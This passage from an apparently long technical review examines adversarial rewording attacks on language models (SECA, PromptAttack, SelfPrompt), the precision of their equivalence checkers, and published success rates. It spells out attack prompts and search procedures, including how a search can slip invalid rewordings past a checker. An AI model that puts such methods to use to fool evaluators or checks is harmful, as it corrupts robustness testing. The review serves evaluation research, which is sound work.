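$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 60 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely ones. Liang and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and counted only the excess over 60. Across three target models, SECA's prompts had an average excess of 0.33 to 1.06, compared with 1.08 for the original questions. Prompts from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the token-by-token search, had an average excess of 308 to 1,255.

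This is good evidence that SECA's prompts read like ordinary English, but perplexity is computed without the original question, so it can't show whether the meaning changed. "24 = 3p" is about as predictable as "24 = 2p", and "Respond falsely" is fluent. Perplexity can also penalize a fair question for containing rare names. In the document study, prompts from the same SECA variant, run against the same small model, had an average perplexity of 92 on one dataset and 1,153 on another, whose questions include names such as "Speicher Allgemeine". In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) divided the paraphrase's perplexity by the original's, which cancels much of that effect. They used the ratio to judge whether a paraphrase sounded natural and scored meaning separately.

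### How often people disagree with the checker

A checker's precision is the share of the rewordings it passes that people also accept. Its recall is the share of the rewordings accepted by people that it also passes. A checker with low recall discards good rewordings, but low precision is worse for a stress test because it lets bad rewordings into the results, where they can look like model failures.

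Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The table gives the published figures for three checkers. Chataigner and colleagues use a set of automatic rules and scores as their checker, and each of their rows covers one kind of paraphrase.

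| Checker | Compared with | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECA's checker (Liang and colleagues) | Annotator A | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| | Annotator B | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.629 |
| Gemini judge (*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations*) | Annotator 1 | 0.815 | 0.880 | 0.680 |
| | Annotator 2 | 0.893 | 0.806 | 0.639 |
| Automatic filter (Chataigner and colleagues), formal style | Annotators | 0.926 | 0.900 | |
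| Same filter, changed prepositions | Annotators | 0.887 | 0.907 | |
| Same filter, African American English | Annotators | 0.827 | 0.765 | |
| Same filter, synonyms | Annotators | 0.666 | 0.906 | |
| Same filter, active to passive or back | Annotators | 0.426 | 0.724 | |

SECA's checker never rejected a rewording that either annotator accepted, but it passed many that they did not accept. The published figures are consistent with a sample of 52 pairs in which the checker passed 31, annotator A accepted 24 of those 31, and annotator B accepted 21 of them. On these counts, the checker and annotator A agree on 45 of the 52 pairs, or 86.5%. Chance alone would give about 49% agreement, so kappa is 0.735, as published.

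With only 31 passes, the precision is uncertain. The 95% interval around annotator A's 77% runs from about 60% to 89%. If a rewording had to satisfy both annotators, the precision could be at most 21/31 (68%) and might be as low as 14/31 (45%), depending on how much their objections overlapped. Liang and colleagues describe the agreement as reasonably strong and say it validates their choice of checker. Kappa supports the first claim. But precision matters more for counting successful attacks, and the annotators each judged roughly a quarter to a third of the passes invalid.

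The Gemini judge did better on precision. Its validation covered 150 examples drawn at random from different models, attacks and datasets. The two annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.634, slightly below the judge's kappa with either of them, so some of the disagreement comes from questions that are hard to judge. Even when the annotators agree, both may have missed the same small change.

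Chataigner and colleagues had human annotators assess 4,452 paraphrases that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 made from the background text of a test for gender bias. For each text, a model wrote up to five candidates and ranked them. Some were very good, but quality varied within each set. The hardest task was switching between active and passive voice, as in "Pat loves Chris" and "Chris is loved by Pat". The models often rearranged the sentence without changing the voice, replaced other words with synonyms, or left out relevant content. The annotators rejected more than half of the results that passed the automatic filter.

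Wu and colleagues cite this study when they warn that a writer model may change the intent of a prompt, but it only partly supports the warning. A paraphrase counted as good only if it followed the instruction exactly, sounded natural and kept the original meaning, so a rewrite that kept the meaning but added one unrequested synonym failed. The figures don't show how many of the rejected paraphrases had changed in meaning. Chataigner and colleagues also set the filter's thresholds to best match human annotations, so the filter might do worse on new text.

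Zhu and colleagues showed five volunteers 100 altered instructions alongside the originals and asked whether each pair meant the same. The researchers report that people found at least 85% acceptable, but the caption to the results describes 85% as the average over all volunteers and attacks. The review left out attacks that append irrelevant text. The volunteers rejected an instruction to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'" instead of choosing. They accepted one full of typos, such as "grammXatically", which is fair because a reader can still recover the original. Their acceptance of "Resolve the following mathematical answer", where the original had "question", is harder to defend, though most readers would guess what the writer wanted.

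The main results in that paper include the unacceptable prompts, but Zhu and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis without them. This is stronger support than the 85% figure. Faghih and colleagues made a similar check, in which people agreed on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 paraphrase pairs, depending on the dataset. A stricter filter with several judges raised agreement further without changing the findings.

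Even a small error rate can matter when a test uses several paraphrases per question. If 5% of paraphrases are invalid and each question has five, about 23% of questions have at least one invalid paraphrase ($1 - 0.95^5$). A majority vote over the five answers would usually cancel the effect of a single invalid paraphrase, but a measure that flags a question whenever any answer differs could flag it because of that paraphrase alone.

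### How many breaks are real?

Suppose 100 rewordings pass a checker with a precision of 0.774, and the target model's answer breaks on 37 of them. About 77 of the rewordings are valid and 23 are not, but we don't know which ones caused the breaks. If none of the invalid rewordings did, all 37 breaks are real. If all 23 did, only 14 are. In general, with $n$ rewordings that passed, precision $p$ and $b$ breaks, the number of valid breaks lies between

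$$\max\big(0,\; b - (1-p)\,n\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(b,\; p\,n)$$

With annotator B's precision of 0.677, the lower limit drops to about 5.

If valid and invalid rewordings were equally likely to break the answer, about 29 of the 37 breaks would be real. But invalid rewordings probably break answers more often, because a correct answer to a changed question also counts as a break. If 20% of the valid rewordings and 80% of the invalid ones break the answer, the valid ones produce about 15 breaks and the invalid ones about 18. Fewer than half of the breaks would then be real, even though more than three quarters of the rewordings were valid.

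### Why a search finds the checker's mistakes

The problem gets worse when a search selects the rewordings. The search keeps those that make the wrong answer more likely, and changing the question is an effective way to do that. If the target answer is 8, a rewording with the equation "24 = 3p" scores higher than any that preserves the meaning, because 8 is now correct, and only the checker can keep it out of the results.

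We can also use SECA's validation figures to calculate how often the checker passes an unfair rewording. Annotator A considered 28 of the 52 pairs unfair, and the checker passed 7 of those (25%). Annotator B considered 31 unfair, and the checker passed 10 (32%). If each unfair rewording has a 25% chance of passing and the errors are independent, a search that submits ten of them has a 94% chance of getting at least one through.

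Precision also depends on how many of the candidates the checker receives are fair. For example, a checker might pass every fair rewording and 25% of the unfair ones. If 90 of 100 candidates are fair, it passes those 90 and two or three others, so its precision is about 97%. If the search has started to produce mostly changed questions and only 10 of the 100 are fair, it passes those 10 and about 22 others, so its precision is about 31%. This may partly explain why people approved so many more of Faghih and colleagues' ordinary paraphrases than of SECA's rewordings. But the two studies also used different questions, writer models and raters, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

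*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations* provides more direct evidence. One of its attacks replaces words in the question and uses cosine similarity to screen candidates during the search. A judge model then tests the final prompt for two-way entailment. With similarity thresholds from 0.75 to 0.90, the search appeared to succeed on every question for both target models, but the judge rejected between 85% and 100% of the results. Even at 0.99, the strictest threshold, excluding the successes that the judge rejected lowered the success rate from 80% to 20% on one model and from 83% to 17% on the other. The rates are consistent with samples of only about 12 to 15 questions, which is too few to rank the thresholds but enough to show that a search can satisfy a similarity score almost entirely with invalid prompts.

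The goal of a search can make this more likely. Several attacks in the same study searched for rewordings that raised the probability of the reply "Unable to answer". A rewording can easily do this by asking for something that isn't in the document, such as a "total number per share", so the search favors changes in meaning that the checker is supposed to exclude.

Liang and colleagues report a semantic equivalence error of 0.00 for SECA on all three models in their main comparison. The error is 1 if the checker rejects the final prompt and 0 if it accepts it. But SECA only keeps prompts that this same checker has already accepted, so the score would be zero, or very close to it, however many questions with changed meanings the checker had wrongly accepted. The checker's results for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, whose prompts it nearly always rejected, are informative because that search ran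 without it. For SECA, the independent evidence is the human review. If the final prompts resemble the reviewed sample, their true error is closer to 23% or 32%.

One remedy is to check the rewordings before the target model answers any of them. *The Wording Effect* (2026) does this in its study of how benchmark scores change with wording, then runs every target model on all the variations that pass. The checker still makes mistakes, but the target's answers can't influence which mistakes get through. An adversarial search can't work this way because it needs the target's answers to guide it. However, people, or at least a different model from the one that guided the search, can check the successful attacks afterward. There are far fewer successes than candidates, so this takes much less work than reviewing every candidate.

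### Checking the added sentences

Noise prompts add sentences but leave the question itself unchanged, so measuring similarity or entailment between two questions is not useful here. Wu and colleagues instead tested whether the added sentences stayed on topic, differed from one another, and were neutral.

For the first, they gave each sentence to another model, Qwen3-8B, without its question or answer. The model assigned each sentence to one of six broad areas, such as arithmetic, statistics or programming, and its choice matched the intended area for about 96% of them. This rules out large numbers of random distractors, but it doesn't test neutrality, because a misleading hint can be on topic, as the one about Sydney is.

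To keep the sentences varied, Wu and colleagues discarded any new sentence whose embedding was too close to that of an earlier one. They set the cutoff by having GPT-4.1 write 50 paraphrases of each of 30 sentences. Ninety-five percent of the paraphrase pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.8124, so new sentences had to score below that. This means 5% of paraphrase pairs fall below the cutoff. It doesn't follow, as they conclude, that at most 5% of the accepted sentences are redundant, because that share also depends on how often GPT-4.1 repeats itself.

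The neutrality check is the comparison on high-school statistics questions, in which 26 models did about equally well with and without the added sentences. For each model and question, Wu and colleagues drew 30 answers of each kind and calculated

$$\Delta = \text{correct answers with added sentences} - \text{correct answers without}$$

The values centered near zero, which rules out a consistent shift in one direction, at least on this one of the study's six benchmarks.

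Hints that help on some questions and mislead on others can still cancel out in the average, but they would widen the spread of $\Delta$. If a model is right half the time and the sentences have no effect, $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of about 4 by chance ($\sqrt{2 \times 30 \times 0.25}$), so a change from 15 correct answers to 25 or to 5 would stand out.

A wide spread may mean that the added sentences contain hints, or that they are harmless and the model is easily thrown off, which is the weakness the test is meant to detect. The model's answers alone can't show which explanation is right. A tester could find out by showing the question, with and without the added sentence, to people who don't know the answer and checking whether their guesses change.

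## How can a model write an adversarial version of its own question?

Having the target model reword the question itself, with a single prompt per attack, takes the least computation. Xu and colleagues did this in 2023 with a method they named PromptAttack, which needs no access to the model's probabilities or internal workings. They estimated that it took two seconds per item on GPT-3.5, compared with 50 for AdvGLUE.

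### The attack prompt

PromptAttack works on classification tasks. In the paper's best-known example, a film reviewer writes that "the only excitement comes when the credits finally roll" and the audience gets to leave. The correct label is "negative", and GPT-3.5 gets it right. The attack prompt for this review has three parts:

1. The **original input** is the review with its correct label. It ends with the words "is classified as negative".
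2. The **attack objective** sets two conditions for a new sentence. Its meaning must stay the same, and it "should be classified as positive". In tasks with more than two labels, any wrong label will do.
3. The **attack guidance** describes one way to change the sentence and tells the model to output only the result.

Here, the guidance was to add at most two characters to the end of the review, and GPT-3.5 added ":)". When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to classify the tone of the new version, it answered "positive".

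The guidance always contains one of nine instructions:

- **Characters:** put typos in up to two words, change up to two letters, or add up to two characters at the end.
- **Words:** replace up to two words with synonyms, delete up to two that add nothing to the meaning, or add up to two neutral ones.
- **Sentence:** append a meaningless handle such as "@fasuv3", paraphrase the sentence, or change its syntax.

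Some items consist of two texts, such as a pair of questions that may be duplicates. The model then changes only one of them.

Next comes the filter. If $x$ is the original and $\tilde{x}$ the new version, the text that goes to the target is

$$g(x,\tilde{x}) = \begin{cases} \tilde{x} & \text{if } h_{\text{word}}(x,\tilde{x}) \le \tau_1 \text{ and } h_{\text{BERT}}(x,\tilde{x}) \ge \tau_2 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

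Here $h_{\text{word}}$ is the share of changed words and $h_{\text{BERT}}$ is the BERTScore. The word limit $\tau_1$ is 15%, and the BERTScore cutoff $\tau_2$ is between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on the task. The film review has 16 words, so adding a smiley is a change of about 6%, which is under the limit. On short texts, the filter is stricter than the instructions, because a two-word change passes only if the text has at least 14 words.

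When the filter rejects a new version, the original takes its place. The model has already classified the original correctly, so a rejected version counts as a failed attack. The success rate therefore depends on both how well the model writes and how easily it is fooled, so a model that writes badly can look robust.

Xu and colleagues strengthened the attack by adding five examples of sentences changed according to the instruction and by running all nine instructions on every item. If several versions fooled the model, they kept the one with the highest BERTScore, and if none did, they kept the original.

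The attack prompt has to include the correct label. A tester who doesn't know the label could use the model's first answer instead. A successful attack would then show that the answer is unstable, but not whether it was right.

### Results on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

The experiments covered five types of task from the GLUE collection: judging whether a film review is positive or negative, spotting duplicate questions, and three tasks about how two texts relate, such as whether one follows from the other. One of those three has two test sets, so there are six sets of results. The target models were GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old.

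The table gives average attack success rates in percent. "Nine instructions" means that an attack counts if any of the nine versions works.

| Target | AdvGLUE | Nine instructions | Same, without filter | Nine instructions with examples | Same, without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25.51 | 42.54 | 59.90 | 48.34 | 59.15 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.58 | 50.82 | 71.73 | 40.08 | 72.63 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40.76 | 63.20 | 82.31 | 61.80 | 83.17 |

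Adding examples made almost no difference without the filter, but with the filter it helped GPT-3.5 and hurt Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B tended to copy the arrow from the examples, and the filter rejected many of its attacks as a result. Its drop from 50.82% to 40.08% therefore reflects how it writes attacks more than how robust it is.

No single instruction came close to the combined rate. On GPT-3.5, the individual averages ran from 3.2% (synonyms) to 14.6% (changed letters), and with examples from 6.8% (synonyms) to 17.0% (changed syntax). All are below AdvGLUE's 25.5%, so PromptAttack's lead depends on having nine attempts at each item. If the nine instructions had succeeded independently, nearly 70% of items would have failed at least once. The actual figure of 48% means the attacks tended to break the same items.

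The averages also hide large differences between prompt styles. Xu and colleagues tried four styles of classification prompt, two of which included solved examples. When Llama-2-7B had to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the nine instructions succeeded 5% and 7% of the time without solved examples, and 88% and 83% of the time with them. The published figure of 46% is the average of these four rates. Xu and colleagues suspect that the solved examples confused the small model. Llama-2-7B may also have given almost everything the same label when it had no solved examples, which would make its answers hard to flip even if it did the task poorly.

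### Did the meaning stay the same?

The two conditions in the attack objective are hard to reconcile. Xu and colleagues wanted a sentence that keeps the original meaning but fools the model. At the start of the prompt, "is classified as negative" refers to the correct label. A few lines later, the new sentence "should be classified as positive", with no indication that this label is supposed to be wrong. A model that interprets "classified" the same way both times has to write a sentence that really is positive, and the easiest way to do that is to change the meaning.

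The paper gives one successful attack for each of the nine instructions, all on film reviews. At least two of the nine changed the opinion expressed in the review. One review jokes that a director should keep his ski mask because robbery may be the only way to pay for his next film. The paraphrase says the mask "may provide the necessary means to finance his next project", which removes the robbery and most of the insult. Another review calls a film an "endurance challenge" with almost nothing of interest in it. The new version calls it an "exhilarating" challenge, which is praise. In a third case, the instruction was to add neutral words, but the model added "effectively", which is mildly approving.

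The success rates on GPT-3.5 are consistent with this. Each cell in the table gives the rate in percent, first without examples and then with five examples. The last column is the average of the other five sets of results.

| Instruction | Film reviews | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 → 3.1 | 11.2 → 11.4 |
| Changed letters | 17.8 → 18.9 | 14.0 → 16.1 |
| Characters at the end | 3.9 → 5.5 | 9.9 → 11.3 |
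| Synonyms | 1.4 → 6.4 | 3.6 → 6.8 |
| Deleted words | 4.9 → 6.2 | 5.4 → 8.9 |
| Added neutral words | 21.7 → 33.7 | 7.3 → 9.3 |
| Random handle | 22.4 → 25.8 | 12.0 → 13.1 |
| Paraphrase | 10.4 → 39.2 | 9.4 → 10.1 |
| Changed syntax | 17.6 → 48.9 | 10.6 → 10.6 |

Adding examples roughly tripled the success of paraphrases and syntax changes on film reviews, but had almost no effect on the other tasks. If the examples had taught GPT-3.5 to write better attacks overall, success should have risen on the other tasks too. A plausible explanation is that they encouraged it to shift the sentiment, which takes only a word or two in a review. One of Llama-2-7B's outputs clearly did this, changing humor that "falls flat" to humor that "resonates deeply". Answers on film reviews may also be easier to flip for other reasons, since even the random handle did better on them.

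When Xu and colleagues tested possible defenses, having GPT-3.5 reason step by step before classifying film reviews raised the attacks' success rate from 77% to 86%. This also suggests that the attacks had made some of the reviews positive, since a more careful reader would then call them positive more often. If the attacks had worked by exploiting careless reading, reasoning should have lowered the rate.

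The entailment tasks have the same weakness, though it is harder to see in the numbers. One original sentence places the home of the Greek gods on the summit of Mount Olympus, "in Thessaly". If a rewording drops "in Thessaly", the sentence no longer entails that Mount Olympus is in Thessaly, and a model is right to change its answer.

In the method's favor, most of the instructions allow only tiny edits, and the filter removes some bad attacks, cutting the strongest version's successes on GPT-3.5 by 18%. Even without film reviews, PromptAttack's strongest version has an average success rate of 43.0% on GPT-3.5, against 24.0% for AdvGLUE.

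But adding "effectively" to an 11-word review is well within the word limit, and the limit doesn't apply to paraphrases. The obvious check is to have people label the altered texts, as Wang and colleagues did for AdvGLUE. Xu and colleagues report no such check, so the 48.34% is best read as an upper estimate of how often this attack caused real errors.

### The smiley

Xu and colleagues highlight in their abstract that a simple emoji can "easily mislead" GPT-3.5, but the rates in the table don't support "easily". The emoji came from the instruction to add characters at the end, which succeeded on 3.9% of film reviews, or 5.5% with examples.

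It is also doubtful whether a smiley is a fair perturbation in a test of sentiment. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (James, Christofilogiannis and colleagues, 2026) notes that people widely treat emoji as a compact way to convey feeling, which researchers often summarize with a single sentiment score. *Emojis Decoded* (2024) tested how much emoji matter to ChatGPT by removing them from tweets. GPT-3.5 changed its sentiment label for 19.5% of the tweets and GPT-4 for 18.1%. The paper warns that removing an emoji may also change the true sentiment, and the same must be true of adding one. One of the classification prompts in PromptAttack asks for the "tone" of the statement, which a smiley is meant to convey.

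Even so, GPT-3.5 probably made a mistake on this review. Most readers would take the smiley as sarcasm, or as delight at getting out of the theater, and would still call the review negative. But the added text isn't neutral, because it gives the model a reason to prefer "positive". The example therefore shows that GPT-3.5 gave a superficial cue too much weight, not that a meaningless change can flip the answer.

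The random handle is better evidence for that. A string like "@kjdjq2" expresses no opinion, yet adding it to a review that called a film "kind of heartwarming" changed GPT-3.5's answer from positive to negative. This instruction worked on 22% of film reviews. However, GPT-3.5 may sometimes have altered the rest of the sentence too, since the objective encouraged it to, and some answers may have changed by chance because Xu and colleagues left the model's settings at their defaults. Using a simple program to append the handles and running GPT-3.5 at temperature 0 would address both problems.

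### What happened with newer models?

PromptAttack did far worse in a later test. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested PromptAttack's strongest version on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, with both filters switched off to give it the best chance. The models had to recognize spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political statements. The attack's success rate was zero in seven of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and never above 1.15%. The comparable unfiltered rate for GPT-3.5 was 59%.

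Sultana and colleagues conclude that modern models no longer fall for minor changes. That is probably part of the explanation, but the tasks changed too. A spam message usually contains several signs of being spam, and changing two letters leaves most of them in place, whereas a one-line film review may depend on a single word. Testing the newer models on the original GLUE tasks would give a clean comparison. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B are old by now, so the result doesn't show how current models would do.

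Models still tend to change the meaning of the text they rewrite. Sultana and colleagues also built attacks that use feedback from failed attempts, and these succeeded much more often. When they read the results, however, the rewritten hate speech and toxic comments seemed less aggressive, and the spam had often lost its links and phone numbers. If the offensive or fraudulent part of a message is gone, its new label may be correct.

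*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write adversarial variants of multiple-choice questions about the news. The variants contained errors, to test whether models would point them out or go along with them. Grok 4 answered 70% of the variants correctly and GPT-5 answered 19%, although frontier models had scored above 90% on well-formed questions. Accepting a false premise is a weakness, but a different one from changing an answer when the question's meaning stays the same.

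### SelfPrompt

PromptAttack starts from a benchmark that people have already labelled. Pei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfPrompt*, wanted to test models in specialized fields where no such benchmark exists, so they made the original questions automatically as well. Their source is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of subject, predicate and object, such as (Alan Turing, field of work, logic). The procedure has five steps:

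1. Each triplet gets one of three labels at random. A "true" triplet stays as it is. For an "entity error", the subject or object changes, so that Turing's field becomes opera. For a "predicate error", the relation changes, so that logic becomes the position Turing played on a team.
2. A template or the target model turns the triplet into a sentence, such as "Alan Turing works in the field of logic".
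3. The target model classifies the sentence under one of the three labels.
4. The target model then paraphrases the sentence. Its instructions are to keep the meaning unchanged and to produce a sentence that "should be classified into a different label". As in PromptAttack, five examples are optional.
5. A filter discards paraphrases that are not fluent enough or not similar enough to the original, and the target model classifies the rest.

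The filter uses two scores between 0 and 1. With $P$ the perplexity of the paraphrase and $c$ the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two sentences,

$$\text{fluency} = \frac{e^{-5/L} - 1}{e^{-5} - 1}, \quad L = \ln(P + e - 1), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{e^{5c} - e^{-5}}{e^{5} - e^{-5}}$$

A paraphrase passes if its fluency is above 0.69 and its fidelity is above 0.60. These thresholds correspond to a perplexity $P$ below about 74 and a cosine similarity $c$ above about 0.90.

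The objective has the same flaw as PromptAttack's. If the sentence about Turing is true and the paraphrase should get the label "entity error", the simplest way to get that label is to name the wrong person or field. A similarity score may not catch a single changed name, and Pei and colleagues report no human review of the paraphrases.

They tested eight models on a general graph drawn from Wikipedia, a medical one and a biological one, with 1,000 adversarial prompts in each condition. The table shows percent accuracy on the general graph with template-written sentences and no examples. Guessing would score about 33%.

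| Target | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on paraphrases | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.8 | 54.9 | 0.620 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.2 | 58.9 | 0.631 |
| Phi-3-mini | 56.0 | 53.2 | 0.607 |
| Phi-3-small | 57.9 | 57.5 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 28.7 | 0.404 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.3 | 49.1 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 61.2 | 0.661 |
| GPT-4o | 58.3 | 43.2 | 0.496 |

Most models lost three points or less, which is hard to distinguish from chance with samples of this size, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on the paraphrases. Only GPT-4o dropped sharply. Pei and colleagues attribute GPT-4o-mini's better score to its later release. But each model wrote its own test, so GPT-4o may have written harder paraphrases or changed the meaning more often.

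Another problem is that Llama-3.1-8B was guessing on the originals, so it had no reliable answers for a paraphrase to overturn. The low accuracy may be partly due to the three labels, which can overlap. The classification prompt gives "Albert Einstein disproved the Theory of Relativity" as an example of a predicate error, but changing the theory would also correct the sentence, which would make it an entity error.

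The robustness score makes the results harder still to interpret. With $A_O$ the accuracy on the originals and $A_A$ the accuracy on the paraphrases, it is

$$R = \sin\!\Big(\frac{\pi}{2}\, A_A \Big(1 - \frac{A_O^{1.7}}{1.7}\Big)\Big)$$

If two models do equally well on the paraphrases, Pei and colleagues wanted the one that did worse on the original questions to score higher. As a result, a model that answers everything correctly before and after paraphrasing scores only 0.60, while a model that is right 60% of the time before and after scores 0.65, even though neither loses any accuracy. The two accuracies are more informative than the score, and they are not always consistent with it. For GPT-4o on the biological graph, the published accuracies in the same condition give a score of about 0.60, but the published score is 0.494.

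Pei and colleagues conclude that robustness in general knowledge doesn't carry over to specialized fields. On the general graph, the larger Gemma and Phi models scored higher than the smaller ones in every condition. On the medical and biological graphs, the smaller Gemma model did better than the larger one in six of eight conditions. They attribute this to the small model understanding specialized text less well, which makes it less susceptible to adversarial statements. A simpler possibility is that both Gemma models were closer to guessing on the specialized graphs, scoring 40% to 47% on the originals, so they had fewer correct answers to lose.

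Only SelfPrompt's paraphrasing step is a perturbation test in the sense used here, since it rewords a sentence that already has a correct label. The earlier swap of Turing's field for opera deliberately changes the correct answer to create a new question. The sentences also come from a database, so the method can't start from a question that someone has just asked. It can estimate how steadily a model handles facts in a field such as medicine, but to test one particular answer, a tester would first have to express that answer as a triplet and know whether the triplet is true.

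## How does repeated search find a rewording that breaks an answer?

Unlike PromptAttack and SelfPrompt, SECA asks the writer model only for faithful rewordings and never mentions a wrong answer. It steers the rewordings towards an error through selection. The search measures how far each rewording moves the target model towards a wrong option, keeps the ones that move it furthest, and has the writer model reword those again.

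### The problem as an equation

SECA works on multiple-choice questions. Before the search starts, it picks the wrong option that the target model finds most likely, such as 8 for the equation 24 = 2p. With $x_0$ the original question, $x$ a rewording, $y^*$ the letter of the chosen wrong option and $P_T$ the target's probability, Liang and colleagues look for

$$\max_{x}\; \log P_T(y^* \mid x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{SE}(x, x_0) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; x \in \mathcal{X}_W$$

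$\mathrm{SE}$ is 1 if the checker labels the two questions semantically equivalent and 0 otherwise. $\mathcal{X}_W$ is the set of prompts that the writer model can produce. SECA uses membership in this set in place of a separate coherence test during the search, because Liang and colleagues assume that a language model asked for a rewording will return normal English.

The search needs the probability that the target model assigns to one token, the letter of the answer, but no access to the model's internal workings. It can therefore run on commercial models whose providers reveal token probabilities.

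### Two rounds of the search

SECA keeps three wordings at a time. At the start, all three are copies of the original question. Each round then has four steps:

1. The writer model produces three rewordings of each wording, nine in all.
2. The target model reads each one, and the search records the probability of the wrong option. It drops any rewording that doesn't beat the best so far.
3. The checker compares the remaining rewordings with the original question and rejects those that aren't equivalent.
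4. The search adds the accepted rewordings to the old ones, keeps the three with the highest probability, and starts again from those.

The table shows a smaller version of the search that keeps two wordings and asks for two rewordings of each. SECA produced the four accepted rewordings for this question, but the other rewordings and all the probabilities are made up.

| Round | Wording | Wrong option | Result |
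|---|---|---|---|
| Start | What is the wild progenitor of maize? | 4% | Starting point |
| 1 | Which wild species is the ancestor of maize? | 7% | Kept |
| 1 | What is the wild ancestor identified as the original source of corn? | 12% | Kept, new best |
| 1 | Which wild plant did maize come from? | 3% | Dropped before the check |
| 1 | Which cultivated crop is most closely related to maize? | 60% | Rejected by the checker |
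| 2 | Which ancient species of plant is recognized as the primary progenitor of maize? | 19% | Kept |
| 2 | Which ancient plant is recognized as the primary ancestor of modern corn? | 31% | Kept, new best |
| 2 | What wild plant is corn's ancestor? | 8% | Dropped before the check |
| 2 | Which ancient crop did farmers grow before corn? | 70% | Rejected by the checker |

In the second round, a rewording has to beat 12% instead of 4%. It also starts from a wording that has already changed once, and small shifts in meaning can add up, so the checker always compares each rewording with the original question rather than the version it was made from.

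A writer model that gets the same request repeatedly tends to return nearly the same sentence. SECA varies the request by picking a verb, a style and a task at random from lists, as in "devise a nuanced restatement" or "craft a sophisticated paraphrase".

Liang and colleagues ran the search for up to 30 rounds, or 270 rewordings, per question. Their rule was to stop early if a log-probability exceeded 1.0, but log-probabilities are never above 0, so the rule as described would never apply. An attack took about two minutes.

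### What counts as success

The 347 test questions came from 16 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Liang and colleagues asked the target model each final question up to 30 times at temperature 1. They counted a success if at least one reply both chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that GPT-4.1 classed as false or as misrepresenting the question.

By this measure, SECA raised the success rate from 48.20% to 80.29% on Llama-3-3B and from 10.19% to 36.86% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Both results come from subsets of 218 questions, which Liang and colleagues used to save time when comparing SECA with another attack.

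The first number in each pair is the rate for the original question. Llama-3-3B failed on almost half of the questions, even though the filter had kept only those where the correct option was the model's most probable answer, because sampling at temperature 1 sometimes produces less probable options. A 2% chance of a wrong answer on each try becomes a 45% chance of at least one in 30 tries. Best-of-30 success measures whether a wrong answer can occur at all. The rate for a single try matters more to someone who asks a question once.

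Liang and colleagues published both rates for each subject on the full set of questions. The table shows the averages over the 16 subjects, in percent.

| Target | Original, one try | SECA, one try | Original, best of 30 | SECA, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 4 | 23 | 47 | 81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7 | 29 | 56 | 83 |
| Llama-2-13B | under 1 | 6 | 11 | 47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | under 1 | 17 | 7 | 33 |
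| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0 | 13 | 2 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | under 1 | 18 | 1 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 1 | 25 | 5 | 35 |

The one-try results are stronger evidence for SECA than the headline figures. GPT-4o-Mini almost never failed on the original questions but failed on 18% of single tries after rewording, and repeated sampling can't explain the increase.

The two SECA columns also show how consistently a rewording caused failure. On the questions where GPT-4.1-Nano failed at least once, it failed on about 71% of tries (24.5 divided by 34.6, before rounding). The figure is about 28% for Llama-3-3B and 14% for Llama-2-13B. So a successful rewording usually reversed GPT-4.1-Nano's answer, whereas the Llama models still answered correctly on most tries, though less consistently than before. A smaller run on GPT-4, with about 100 questions, resembled the GPT-4.1-Nano run, with failure rates of 29% on one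 try and 34% in the best of 30.

The size of the increase in the wrong option's probability doesn't predict how many answers break. SECA multiplied that probability by about 5 on Llama-3-8B and by several thousand on GPT-4o-Mini (geometric averages), yet it broke far more answers on Llama-3-8B. The wrong option's initial probability on GPT-4o-Mini was so low that even a thousandfold increase often left it improbable. For example, multiplying a probability of one in a million by 4,000 raises it to only 0.4%.

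### How much of this is due to the search?

The only other attack in these experiments was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which succeeded 6% of the time on Llama-3-3B and under 1% on Qwen-2.5-7B, less often than leaving the question unchanged. It starts by attaching a meaningless string to the question. This made the chosen wrong option less likely, and 300 steps of optimization didn't make up for that drop. Outperforming it is therefore weak evidence that the repeated search is effective.

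A more informative comparison would give the writer model the same 270 attempts without feedback and take the best one. Liang and colleagues don't report that comparison, but they show that the probability of the wrong option rises over the rounds and levels off by the 30th for most models. Attempts without feedback would also produce some rise, because the best score can never go down in this procedure.

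The test format also helped the attack. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is option:", so the target has to print a letter before it works out the answer. In the published example, the question is "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" The model prints the letter for 8, then gives "24/2=12/2=6/1=8" as its explanation. SECA tests only a first guess here, and a model that did the division before answering would probably have avoided the mistake.

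Liang and colleagues found that the attack worked less well on subjects that depend on recalling facts, such as international law, than on subjects that need reasoning. On GPT-4o-Mini, the best-of-30 success rate was 7% for law and 46% for mathematics. But it was also 46% for clinical knowledge, which involves much recall, and each subject had only about 22 questions.

### Are longer questions harder?

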